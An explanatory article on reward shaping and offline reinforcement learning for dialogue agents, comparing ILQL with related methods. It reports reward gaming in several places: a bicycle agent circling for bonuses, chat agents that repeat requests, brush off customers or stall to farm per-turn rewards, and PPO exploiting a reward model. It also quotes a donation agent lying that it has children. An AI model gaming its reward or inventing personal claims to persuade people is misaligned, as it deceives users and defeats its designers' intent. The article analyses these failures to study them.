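Extra rewards can easily teach the wrong thing. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. If it also earns 3 for every move in the right direction, it can earn more by riding in circles, because it collects the bonus on each lap and loses nothing extra for turning back. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in a 1998 experiment, where the agent circled its starting point at a radius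 of 20 to 50 metres.

If a shop gives its chat agent a bonus every time a customer supplies her order number, the agent can earn more reward by asking for it twice.

The paper that the slides explain, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traces well-known failures of this kind to rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form starts with a *potential*, Φ(s), a number that the developer assigns to each state. The agent then receives an extra reward for each step:

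F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential adds a bonus to the reward, and moving back subtracts the same amount, apart from discounting.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over a conversation of T steps. The potential of every intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

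If the potential is zero at the end of the conversation, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the conversation started. The agent can't change this total by choosing different replies, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

In the refund example, the final reward is 10 and there is no discounting. The developer sets the potential to 0 at the start, 4 once the agent has the order number, and 7 once it has issued the refund.

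| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets the order number | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent issues the refund | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Customer confirms and leaves | 7 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The shaped rewards still add up to 10, but the agent now starts receiving them at the first step. If the agent gets the order number but the customer then leaves before the agent earns the original reward, the agent receives 4 and then −4, for a total of zero.

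Developers can easily forget that final deduction. Without it, an agent that always collects order numbers and never issues refunds keeps its 4 points. Developers can make a similar mistake with discounting, because a potential that stays the same still produces a small reward. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 7 gives −0.07 for every token that leaves it unchanged, and rounding those amounts to zero breaks the guarantee.

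Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a difference of potentials doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless the developer knows more about the task.

### Effects on ILQL

Klassen notes that shaping lowers both value functions by the potential, whatever policy the agent follows:

Q′(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Φ(h) and V′(h) = V(h) − Φ(h)

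The potential therefore cancels out of the advantages, and with exact values ILQL would produce the same replies with or without shaping.

The same cancellation happens in all three parts of the ILQL loss. The expectile part depends only on Q − V. In the Bellman error, the extra reward and the lower values offset each other:

r + γΦ(h′) − Φ(h) + γ[V(h′) − Φ(h′)] − [Q(h, a) − Φ(h)] = r + γV(h′) − Q(h, a)

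Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(h) from every token's value. This shifts the logged token's value and the soft maximum in the conservatism term by the same amount, so their difference stays the same and shaping can't make the conservatism stronger or weaker.

Rescaling the reward changes the replies, much as changing β does, and the conservatism term makes the effect larger. In the earlier example with α = 1, two equally common tokens with returns of 0 and 1 had Q-values 0.67 apart. With returns of 0 and 10, the Q-values would settle 9.0 apart. A tenfold increase in the reward widens the gap about thirteenfold because the same α is weaker relative to larger rewards. A developer who rescales the reward should retune both α and β.

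### What shaping can still do offline

Much of the usual argument for reward shaping is that it helps exploration. An online agent that gets a bonus for partial progress will return to promising states sooner and find the goal earlier. An offline agent does not choose which conversations it sees, so shaping can't help it in this way.

The remaining benefit of potential-based shaping is a better starting point. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that store their values in tables. One receives shaped rewards, and the other receives the original rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The paper proves that if both see the same experience in the same order, their Q-values change by the same amount at every update. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided that they choose by comparing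 Q-values within a state. In offline training, the logs guarantee that both learners have the same experience, which online training does not.

The table shows how much the head start helps in the refund conversation. It lists the estimated value of each of the three steps, with the potentials added back to the shaped estimates to make them comparable. The true value of each step is 10.

| Sweep | Without shaping | With shaping |
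|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 10 | 4, 7, 10 |
| Second | 0, 10, 10 | 7, 10, 10 |
| Third | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |

Shaping makes the early estimates much better, but the values need three sweeps to become exact with or without it. Shaping therefore helps most when training stops before the values converge, which is likely with long conversations.

How much it helps depends on the potential. Klassen points out that if the potential equals the best possible value of each state, the values left to learn are all zero. Nobody has those values in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. One of the experiments in the slides uses a grid where the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before it reaches a goal. The potential estimates the remaining cost from the number of subgoals completed, n:

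Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here t is a rough estimate of how many steps the whole task takes. A shop could count the completed stages of a refund in the same way.

Shaping may do more for a network than change its starting point. Wiewiora leaves open the possibility that shaping helps an agent with a limited representation of the state. For example, a shop's software might record that a refund has gone through, while the value network has to infer this from a long transcript. A potential based on the record would supply that part of the value, and the network would only have to learn the rest.

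A poor potential can make the network's task harder. If the true value is 10 before and after a customer's message, but a mood classifier makes the potential jump from 2 to 8, the network has to learn a remainder that falls from 8 to 2. The best policy doesn't change, but the network has to learn the classifier's mistakes to cancel them.

### Bonuses and penalties that change the goal

Developers often add a fixed amount to every turn's reward. This is harmless if all conversations have the same length, but they rarely do. The table shows three ways the shop's conversation could go, with no discounting.

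| Conversation | Original return | Return with −0.7 per turn | Return with +0.2 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after 6 turns | 1 | −3.2 | 2.2 |
| Brush-off after 1 turn, then a complaint | −2 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Small talk for 30 turns, then a complaint | −2 | −23 | 4 |

The agent earns the most reward by getting rid of the customer under the penalty and by keeping her talking under the bonus. In this example, the refund would still correctly score higher than the brush-off if the penalty were below 0.6 points per turn.

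A per-turn penalty is not a neutral aid to training, but it may still be the right choice. In the picture game, the aim is to finish quickly, so losing a point per turn is part of the task.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, argue that adding a positive constant to every reward can help offline learning. Their formula for the effect on the values is

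Q′ = Q + b/(1 − γ)

where b is the constant. Every action gains the same amount, so the best action does not change. A network's outputs usually start near zero, however, and training raises the values of logged actions towards their new, higher targets. Unseen actions lag behind and look worse by comparison, which makes the agent more cautious.

They tested this on simulated control tasks with CQL and with Batch Constrained Q-learning, which restricts the agent to actions resembling those in the data. In all their offline experiments, a positive shift improved performance and a negative shift made it worse. They found the gains fairly robust to the size of the shift but have no theory for choosing it.

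The formula assumes that episodes never end. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, it gives a shift of 100, but a conversation with 30 tokens left gains only 26 and one with 300 left gains 95. The shift therefore favours longer conversations. This also complicates the results from one of the tasks, Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward and a recording can end early if it falls. A bonus for every step rewards the robot for staying upright, which may have helped regardless of any effect on unseen actions.

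A constant potential would avoid this problem. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the potential is −6 everywhere except at the end, where it is 0. Shaping then adds 0.06 to the reward for every token except the last, and 6 to the reward for the last. Every value rises by 6, whatever the length of the conversation. Sun and colleagues tested only constant shifts, so the benefit of a constant potential for dialogue is a prediction.

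Their argument suggests a problem with the rewards in several ILQL experiments. In the picture game, Wordle and the toxicity task, every reward is zero or negative. The true values are therefore at most zero, and an unseen token whose estimated value stays near zero could look better than every token in the logs. ILQL keeps such tokens out of its backups and lowers their estimated values with the conservatism term, so the sign of the reward probably matters less than it would for ordinary Q-learning. It may matter more when the conservatism term is very small, as in Wordle.

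### A new reward for the picture game

Snell and colleagues first based the agent's reward on the absolute distance between the true image and the image that a separate model predicted from the dialogue. They changed this reward because good value functions took a very long time to train on it.

They replaced it with the relative threshold described earlier, which is met when the true image ranks above half of the candidates that initially ranked above it. They say the change made iteration faster, but they published no training curves for the two rewards, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

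The new reward is a redesign rather than potential-based shaping, which could never change which of two dialogues is better. For example, one dialogue might move the true image from 200th place to 90th in two questions, while another moves it to 5th place in six. The first is better under the threshold because it finishes sooner, but the second would probably be better under a reward for the smallest final distance.

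The new reward could have made learning easier by ending conversations as soon as they succeed, so that the reward propagates back through fewer tokens. Its threshold could also have helped because it adjusts to how informative the caption is, whereas an absolute distance mixes the agent's contribution with the difficulty of the image. Snell and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. They made training faster by choosing a simpler objective, which was reasonable for a benchmark but would need more thought if the exact distance mattered to users.

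### Calibrating rewards in court transcripts

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-on-the-Line*, rescale rewards for a different purpose. They want an agent trained on one kind of conversation, such as criminal cases, to work on another, such as labour disputes.

Lin and colleagues' main dataset contains 1,608 cases argued before the US Supreme Court between 2010 and 2020. The arguments average 199 turns and about 9,100 words. At that length, a token-level discount factor (γ) of 0.99 would reduce a final reward to almost nothing, but they treat whole utterances as actions, reward every utterance and use no discounting.

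The agent plays a justice. The reward for each of the justice's utterances is a weighted sum of five scores:

- its similarity to the court's final decision
- its similarity to the laws cited in the case
- its similarity to the object of the dispute
- the strength of sentiment in the attorney's reply
- the similarity of the justice's next utterance to the object of the dispute

The similarity scores compare numerical representations of the texts. Lin and colleagues use sentiment because they expect a clear question to get a definite answer, and they use the next utterance to check whether the discussion stayed on topic.

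Offline data makes this reward possible because the final decision is already known when training begins. But the reward is a loose proxy for good questioning. A justice could score well by repeating phrases from the eventual ruling, and a calm, precise answer from the attorney would score lower than an emotional one.

Their second dataset contains 5,629 Craigslist negotiations, in which the agent plays the buyer. The buyer's benefit from a deal is

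(seller's target − sale price) / (seller's target − buyer's target)

If the seller's target is $200 and the buyer's is $140, a sale at $160 gives the buyer a reward of 40/60, or 0.67. A failed negotiation gives zero. Lin and colleagues add a sentiment score for the seller's next message to this reward and divide the sum by the number of turns.

The calibration starts by training several Q-networks on one domain from different random weights. A language model, Llama 3, supplies candidate replies, and the researchers count how often two networks prefer the same one. They do this in the training domain and in the other domains, which needs no rewards. Then they fit a line:

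agreement in other domains ≈ k × agreement in the training domain + b

The two rates had a correlation of 0.96 after a transformation. Lin and colleagues then multiplied every training reward by k, added b to the reward for the last utterance of each conversation, and retrained the agent.

### Results and an unexplained gain

Lin and colleagues tested the agents by having them rank candidate replies in domains the agents had not trained on. The top-choice score measures how closely an agent's first choice matches what the person said. ROUGE-2 is like ROUGE-L but counts shared pairs of words.

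| Agent | Court: top choice | Court: ROUGE-2 | Bargaining: top choice | Bargaining: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-Line | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Double DQN, the same method without calibration | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| CQL | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| PPO, an online method adapted to logs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GoChat, an earlier dialogue method | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

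Lin and colleagues also had a language model compare their agent's replies with each rival's for style, progress and relevance to the goal. This produced 24 ratios of wins to losses. Their agent won more often than it lost in 15, lost more often in seven and tied in two. The ratios ranged from 0.68 against PPO for relevance in bargaining to 2.98 against CQL for relevance in court.

The differences in top-choice scores are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. The largest gain, in ROUGE-2 for the court data, is also uncertain because the text calls it a ROUGE-L score of 0.80. None of the tests measures whether a negotiation ended in a better price.

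There is a deeper problem with the explanation. Lin and colleagues use γ = 1, and every conversation ends, so the calibration changes a conversation's return from G to

kG + b

If k is 0.8 and b is 0.02, for example, returns of 3 and 5 become 2.42 and 4.02, so the better conversation still has the higher return. As long as k is positive, which the close match between the two agreement rates implies, the ranking of policies stays the same. Both changes are on Ng and colleagues' list of safe ones. Multiplying by k is a positive rescaling, and adding b at the end is potential-based shaping with a potential of −b everywhere before the end.

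With exact values, the agent would choose the same replies after calibration as before. It could learn nothing about labour disputes from calibration beyond what it had learned from criminal cases.

The paper's proof does not fill this gap. It models the agent as a linear classifier and shows that a change of domain reduces its accuracy. But the classifier's choices depend only on the sign of its output, so multiplying that output by a positive number does not change them. In an additional experiment, the researchers added random noise to the numerical representations of replies. The results confirm that a mismatch hurts performance, but they do not show that calibration repairs it.

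Any real gain must then come from imperfect training or from some other difference between the agents. There are several candidates:

- **Step size.** Larger or smaller rewards change the size of the network's errors and so the size of its updates. In the bargaining task, the researchers trained for 10,000 steps at a very low learning rate, so the values may not have converged.
- **Starting values.** A positive b raises the targets above the network's initial outputs, which could produce the caution that Sun and colleagues describe. Agreement rates lie between 0 and 1, though, so b is probably small.
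- **Extra candidates.** Lin and colleagues add the replies from Llama 3 to the training data. It is unclear whether all the rival agents received them too.
- **Chance.** A second training run could score a few hundredths higher without any change to the reward.

Two controls that the paper does not report would help separate these. One would repeat the training with k = 1 and b = 0, and the other would use arbitrary positive values of k. If either resulting agent matched the calibrated one, the link between agreement and reward would be irrelevant.

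Lin and colleagues also plot top-choice scores during training on the bargaining data, and their agent improves faster than the others. This is evidence of convergence in the third sense, at least on a ranking test, but the step-size explanation could fit the result as well as theirs does.

### Good results from wrong rewards

An offline agent can sometimes do well with a reward unrelated to the task. Li, Misra and colleagues (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained around 16,000 agents on simulated control tasks, many with deliberately wrong rewards. They set every reward to zero, drew rewards at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward.

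In Hopper, one of the tasks, many agents trained on wrong rewards moved further than the policy that produced the data, and some beat agents trained on the true reward. The effect appeared to different degrees with five algorithms, including IQL and CQL. The two algorithms designed with provable pessimism were generally the most robust. IQL's results were inconsistent, and CQL failed almost completely on the data for Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

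Li and colleagues explain this through two conditions. The first is pessimism, which discourages an agent from entering situations that the data do not cover. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent behaves approximately as if it were solving

maximise the given reward, subject to staying within the data

The second condition is that the data favour good behaviour. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer recordings tend to show better behaviour. To stay in familiar situations for a long time, the agent has to keep its balance, whatever its reward. Expert recordings have a similar effect, because the agent can stay within them only by acting like an expert.

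The reward matters again when the second condition fails, as it does for HalfCheetah, a running robot whose recordings all last exactly 1,000 steps. In most cases, agents trained on wrong rewards did no better on this task than imitation. When the data came from many different policies, they also generally did worse than agents trained on the true reward, because an agent could then stay within the data by behaving either well or badly. More varied logs can therefore make an agent more sensitive to errors in its reward.

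These experiments involved no dialogue, and conversations may lack the bias that helped Hopper, because a long support conversation is not usually a sign of success. ILQL also gives the end of a conversation a value of zero, so zero rewards give the agent no incentive to avoid ending it. The conservatism term would still raise the values of tokens that are common in the logs, so the agent would imitate the people in those logs, but in an exaggerated way. This imitation could look like success if those people were already good at the task.

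The finding makes it harder to attribute an agent's performance to its reward. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to measure how much the reward contributes. This would be especially useful for Reward-on-the-Line, because its tests favour agents that pick out what a person said from a set of candidates, and an agent might learn to do that from the logs with almost any reward.

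The picture game is close to such a test for ILQL. The ILQL agent trained on the standard reward scored −11.12 when evaluated under the yes/no reward, no better than plain fine-tuning. Staying close to the data could not produce the desired behaviour, and the agent learned it only when trained with a reward that encouraged it.

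## How the method compares with other ways of learning from the same logs

Snell and colleagues, who designed ILQL, also ran most of the comparisons described so far. Three more appeared in 2023, two of them from groups that had not helped design the method. The models in these tests had between 82 million and 20 billion parameters, so the results can't be used to rank the methods for today's much larger models. Later researchers either kept ILQL and improved the logs it learned from or replaced it with a simpler method.

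### Learning from preferred replies

Developers often train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The assistant is then trained online, generating new replies that the reward model scores. The usual algorithm for this last step is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which makes high-scoring replies more likely while limiting how much each update changes the assistant.

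In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) tested ILQL as a substitute for PPO that needs less compute. PPO requires keeping three models in memory, and generating new replies can take up to ten times as long as learning from them. ILQL generates no replies during training. The researchers gave the preferred reply in each logged pair a reward of +1 and the rejected one −1, so ILQL needed no reward model.

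Researchers used PPO and ILQL to train models of up to 20 billion parameters on two datasets, one of summaries of Reddit posts and one of conversations with a helpful assistant. Human annotators then compared each trained model with a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning. On the conversations, annotators preferred the PPO models and the ILQL models at least 60% of the time. On the summaries, the PPO models won more than 70% of comparisons at the two largest sizes, and the ILQL models did slightly worse.

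Havrilla and colleagues say ILQL needed a small fraction of PPO's computation. That is plausible given how the two methods work, but they give timings on the conversation data only for ILQL, so the size of the saving is unknown. The 20-billion-parameter model reached its best reward after 156 minutes on 32 graphics processors, or about 83 processor-hours. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, it reached almost the same reward in about 7.5 processor-hours.

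The ±1 labels worked better than scores from the learned reward model. The best reward model picked the preferred reply in 72% of held-out conversation pairs. The researchers also noticed that ILQL was less prone than PPO to exploiting the reward, probably largely because ILQL trained directly on labels from people's choices and had no reward model to exploit.

The table shows how much the 20-billion-parameter model retained of what it had learned earlier, measured by its accuracy on trivia questions and on predicting the last word of a passage.

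| Training on the conversations | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Last word (LAMBADA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 4.1% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 3.7% | 52.9% |
| PPO without fine-tuning first | 22.7% | 61.8% |
| ILQL | 25.1% | 70.9% |

ILQL preserved nearly all of the original model's knowledge. PPO also preserved most of the model's trivia knowledge when the researchers skipped fine-tuning, so they attribute the loss of knowledge to fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

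This study is good evidence that ILQL can train a 20-billion-parameter model to write replies people prefer. But every training example ended after a single reply, with a reward for that reply alone, so the study did not test whether ILQL can plan across several turns, which is the main reason to use it.

### Rewarding resemblance to a human reply

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* covers a different setting, in which a model suggests replies to a human call-centre agent. A suggestion only has to be close enough to the agent's own words for the agent to click on it. The reward was therefore 1 if the BERTScore between the model's reply and the real one was at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise.

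The researchers fine-tuned models of 82 and 355 million parameters on three sets of task-oriented conversations. They then generated many replies with these models, scored them, and used the scored replies as the logs. They found ILQL more effective at choosing between replies than at writing them, so they tested it only as a ranker. The table shows the share of replies chosen by each method that earned the reward. Every method chose from replies written by the plain fine-tuned model.

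| Ranking method | Retail customer service | Film tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.1% | 38.8% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 26.6% | 42.6% |
| Decision transformer | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| ILQL | 28.5% | 43.9% |

ILQL ranked replies best on one dataset and came just behind the decision transformer on the other. But the decision transformer could also write good replies itself. On the customer-service data, this raised the share of rewarded replies from 27.6% to 32.1%, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 3.4 points from ranking with ILQL. The researchers recommend the decision transformer as the practical choice, especially when data is limited.

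PPO, which trains online, scored 27.4% on the customer-service data, no better than plain fine-tuning. Each pass over the data took 1.95 hours, compared with 1.24 for the decision transformer.

This task is a poor test of ILQL's strengths. Under this reward, the human agent's reply counts as correct even if he recited the returns policy when he should have issued a refund. The model gets no reward for behaving better than the people in the logs, and each example again covers only one reply.

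### Eight tasks with several turns

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, built eight tasks that require several turns. Five are text games. In the other three, the agent talks to a language model to identify an object in twenty questions, guess which city the other speaker comes from, or sell a car. The results were unfavourable for ILQL, and they are more credible because Snell was one of the researchers.

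The main rival to ILQL was the Monte Carlo method. It trains the Q-function directly on the return that followed in the same conversation, with the loss

(Q(h, a) − G)²

where G is the discounted sum of the rewards from that token onwards. There is no Bellman backup and no expectile. The agent then uses the Q-values to adjust a fine-tuned model's token probabilities, much as ILQL does.

The scores in the table are scaled so that 50 is the average return in the logs and 100 is the best return for the task. Two of the games appear twice, once with the agent's location given in the text and once without it. GPT-4 received a few examples in its prompt but no further training.

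| Task | Fine-tuning | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO (online) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Maze, location hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| House navigation | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 67.5 |
| House, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 40.2 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
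| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Twenty questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess the city | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car sales | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

ILQL clearly beat the Monte Carlo method in the maze and the house, but PPO did slightly better than ILQL in the house when the location was hidden. The maze logs contain no good route from start to goal, so the agent has to piece one together from separate parts.

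In all three conversation tasks, however, ILQL did worse than the simpler Monte Carlo method. The Monte Carlo agent needed about 0.3 fewer questions per game in twenty questions and 1.3 fewer in the city game. In car sales, ILQL did worse than filtered fine-tuning and barely better than plain fine-tuning. The Monte Carlo seller had learned to hold out for a high price. In one sample conversation, it refuses three requests for a discount, and the buyer pays $75,000 on a budget of $70,000.

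PPO also did worse than the Monte Carlo method in every conversation, although it could train on new conversations with the simulated partner. Abdulhai and colleagues limited it to fewer than 100,000 new samples and report that its performance sometimes improved for a while during training and then collapsed.

GPT-4 beat every trained model in both guessing games. The researchers suggest this is because they built these tasks from conversations written by GPT-3.5, a closely related model. Even so, a developer should check what a strong model can do with a good prompt before training a small one on logs.

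### Why ILQL lost the conversations

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that backups may be harder to scale to complex text. The chess endgames don't fit this explanation well, because their text is just positions and moves, yet the Monte Carlo agent won 69.3% of its games and ILQL won 56.7%.

As in conversations, situations in the chess endgames rarely repeat, and 93% of the positions in the endgame logs are unique. In the maze, the agent reaches the same squares again and again, so the expectile can draw on several logged choices at each one. This fits the earlier inference that the expectile does little for histories that occur only once unless the network generalises well, although one chess task is weak evidence.

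One-step backups spread rewards slowly, which may matter too, since the Monte Carlo method uses the final outcome at the first token from the first update.

Abdulhai and colleagues also used different values of β in the conversations, 16 for the Monte Carlo method but only 4 for ILQL. ILQL's score in the picture game had improved steadily as β rose from 4 to 16, so a higher β might have narrowed the gap. But they gave the conservatism term a weight of only 0.001, and a high β appears to be risky when that weight is small.

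### Adding better conversations to the logs

None of these methods can learn much from logs in which hardly anyone succeeds. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* addresses this by adding rewritten conversations to the logs. A language model can find better replies more easily in hindsight, because the log already shows how the other person reacted. The paper's charity task starts with 1,017 conversations in which one person asks another to donate up to $2.

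Suppose the shop's agent recited the returns policy and the customer left. The language model might suggest a refund at that point, and a second model would write the customer's likely thanks. ILQL could then learn the value of a refund even though the original logs contained none, but it would be learning from a customer response that a model had made up.

The researchers expanded the dataset to five times its size and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it with ILQL. They compared this agent with several others, including versions of GPT-3.5 that received detailed instructions but no training. Fifteen people talked to the agents and chose how much to donate. Each agent also had 400 conversations with donors simulated by GPT-3.5 using four personalities.

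| Agent | Training conversations | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a list of strategies | None | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 with a search over strategies | None | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Original | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Original and regenerated | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| ILQL | Written from scratch by GPT-3.5 | $0.52 | $0.64 |
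| ILQL | Original and regenerated | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The most useful comparison is between the two agents trained on the same expanded dataset. With simulated donors, ILQL collected $0.85 and filtered fine-tuning collected $0.51, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The researchers observed that agents trained only on successful conversations were too optimistic and handled sceptical donors badly. ILQL also trains on failed conversations, so it can learn which appeals put people off.

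The results with people are much less certain, because each agent had at most 45 conversations with them and donations varied widely. The margin of error on the $0.57 is at least $0.22, well above the lead over GPT-3.5 with a list of strategies.

The table also has no row for ILQL trained on the original conversations alone, so it can't show how much the regenerated ones added. The researchers didn't try the Monte Carlo method on the expanded data either. The advantage over filtered fine-tuning is therefore evidence for learning values, but not necessarily for learning them with backups.

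In one sample conversation, the ILQL agent tells a parent that it has children of its own and hates to see them suffer. A reward based on donations doesn't discourage this kind of lie.

### Weighting whole conversations by reward

A developer can also do without a value network altogether. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, train agents to ask useful questions before they answer. They keep the ordinary fine-tuning loss but multiply it by the reward of the whole conversation, so that training maximises the average over the logs of

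r(τ) × Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here r(τ) is the reward for conversation τ, and the sum covers all of the agent's turns in it. Every turn gets the same weight, whether it helped or not.

The derivation begins with the reward that a new policy would earn. The logs come from a different policy, so each logged conversation has to count in proportion to u, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. These ratios can become enormous. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid them with the inequality

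u ≥ 1 + log u

If rewards are never negative, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound on the new policy's reward. Dropping the terms that training can't change leaves the weighted loss above. The bound is exact when the two policies are the same and gets looser as they diverge. For example, if the new policy makes a conversation ten times as likely, u is 10 but 1 + log u is only 3.3. The method therefore underestimates large improvements on the logged behaviour.

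It is easiest to see what this objective learns by imagining a separate probability for every choice in every history. The best solution is then

π(a|h) ∝ π_β(a|h) × average reward of the logged conversations in which a followed h

This is effectively a Monte Carlo value estimate. It makes a choice more common if the conversations that contained it went well, but it can't distinguish a good choice from bad ones in the same conversation.

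The refund example shows the consequence. In conversation A, the agent opens politely and then recites the returns policy. In conversation B, it accuses the customer and then issues the refund. The undiscounted return is −2 for A and 0 for B. The method requires non-negative rewards, so suppose the shop adds 3 to both, giving 1 and 3. The trained agent then opens with the accusation 75% of the time. A backup would favour the polite opening if the network treated the two conversations as equivalent once the customer had given her order number.

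The constant that the shop adds also matters. If it adds 2, the agent always opens with the accusation, but if it adds 100, the weights are 98 and 100, and the agent chooses between the openings almost at random. With exact Q-values, adding the same constant to the final reward of every conversation would not change the best policy.

Mukherjee and colleagues deal with this by standardising the rewards. They subtract the average reward for the same starting point and divide by the standard deviation, so A and B would get weights of −1 and +1. This requires several conversations from each starting point. These are easy to get with simulated users, which they used to generate 500 conversations for each task, but a shop usually has only one conversation per customer complaint.

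Negative weights also remove the guarantee of a lower bound. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, training can keep increasing the objective by pushing the probability of a bad reply closer to zero. Shea and Yu's method reduces this risk by giving a contradictory reply less weight as it becomes less likely.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that their method earns higher rewards than two forms of supervised fine-tuning and two of DPO. They say those four methods discard information because they use rewards only to select or rank examples. They didn't compare their method with PPO or Q-SFT, partly because, they say, both need token-level reward models. This is a weak reason for leaving out Q-SFT, which, like ILQL, can train on a single reward at the end of a conversation.

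Baheti and colleagues' advantage-filtered training is a compromise between the two approaches. It keeps a simple estimate of V, so it compares a reply's reward with the reward expected at that point in the conversation. This helps when some customers are much harder to please than others. With plain reward weighting, the model would learn mostly from conversations with easy customers, even if the agent did nothing special in them.

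### Storing values as token probabilities

*Q-SFT* keeps the Bellman backup but removes the separate value heads. For each logged token a, training maximises

w log p(a|h) + [(1 − w)/(N − 1)] Σ log p(a′|h)

where the sum covers every other token in the vocabulary and N is the vocabulary's size. The weight w is a Bellman target:

w = r + γ max [p(a′|h′)/π_β(a′|h′)]

A high-valued token gets nearly all the weight, as in ordinary fine-tuning. A low-valued token gets little, and the remaining weight is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

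Suppose that after the customer gives her order number, the logged agents issue a refund half the time and recite the policy half the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the refund is worth 0.8 and the recital 0.1. If we treat each reply as one token, the trained probabilities are about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the refund and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the recital. Dividing each probability by the reply's frequency in the logs recovers the values 0.8 and 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the earlier request for an order number gets a target of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

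The model can start from a pretrained model's output probabilities, and its loss is a form of cross-entropy instead of a squared error. But the developer has to rescale the rewards so that no conversation's total exceeds 1. For example, a shop could give a complaint a reward of 0 and a settled refund a reward of 1.

The formula can also give rare tokens values that are too high, because it divides by their frequency. In the example, the remaining probability of 0.55 is split among about 50,000 other tokens, so each gets roughly 0.000011. If the fine-tuned model gives "forgotten" a probability of one in a million, the ratio is about 11, although no value should exceed 1. A developer would need to cap the ratio or leave such tokens out of the maximum.

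The second weakness appears when the agent writes a reply, using the rule

π(a|h) ∝ π_β(a|h) × exp(β p(a|h))

Here p is no longer divided by the frequency. If the logged agents issued refunds only 1% of the time, p is about 0.008 for the refund and 0.099 for the recital. With β = 8, the rule would roughly halve the odds of a refund relative to a recital, whereas ILQL's rule with exact values would multiply them by about 270. The proof in *Q-SFT* doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that p lies between the true value and the true value times the frequency. As with conservatism, the method may suppress a good choice that the logged agents seldom made.

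Q-SFT nevertheless outperformed ILQL on most tasks in the experiments. The language games used GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters). The household tasks used LLaVA-1.6, which also processes images, and their success rate in the table is an average over six types of task.

| Task | Fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT | Prompted GPT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average reward | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
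| Wordle, average score | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 |
| Twenty questions, average score | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 |
| Household tasks | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% |

In Wordle and chess, the researchers trained both methods from random weights, so Q-SFT could not benefit from pretraining. The two performed equally well in Wordle. Q-SFT's advantages were clearest when it could use a pretrained model, as expected from its design. ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning on the household tasks, one of its poorest published results.

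In another test, the researchers trained larger versions of GPT-2 on only 10% of the twenty-questions data. Q-SFT's lead grew with model size. The largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about how the method would compare on modern models.

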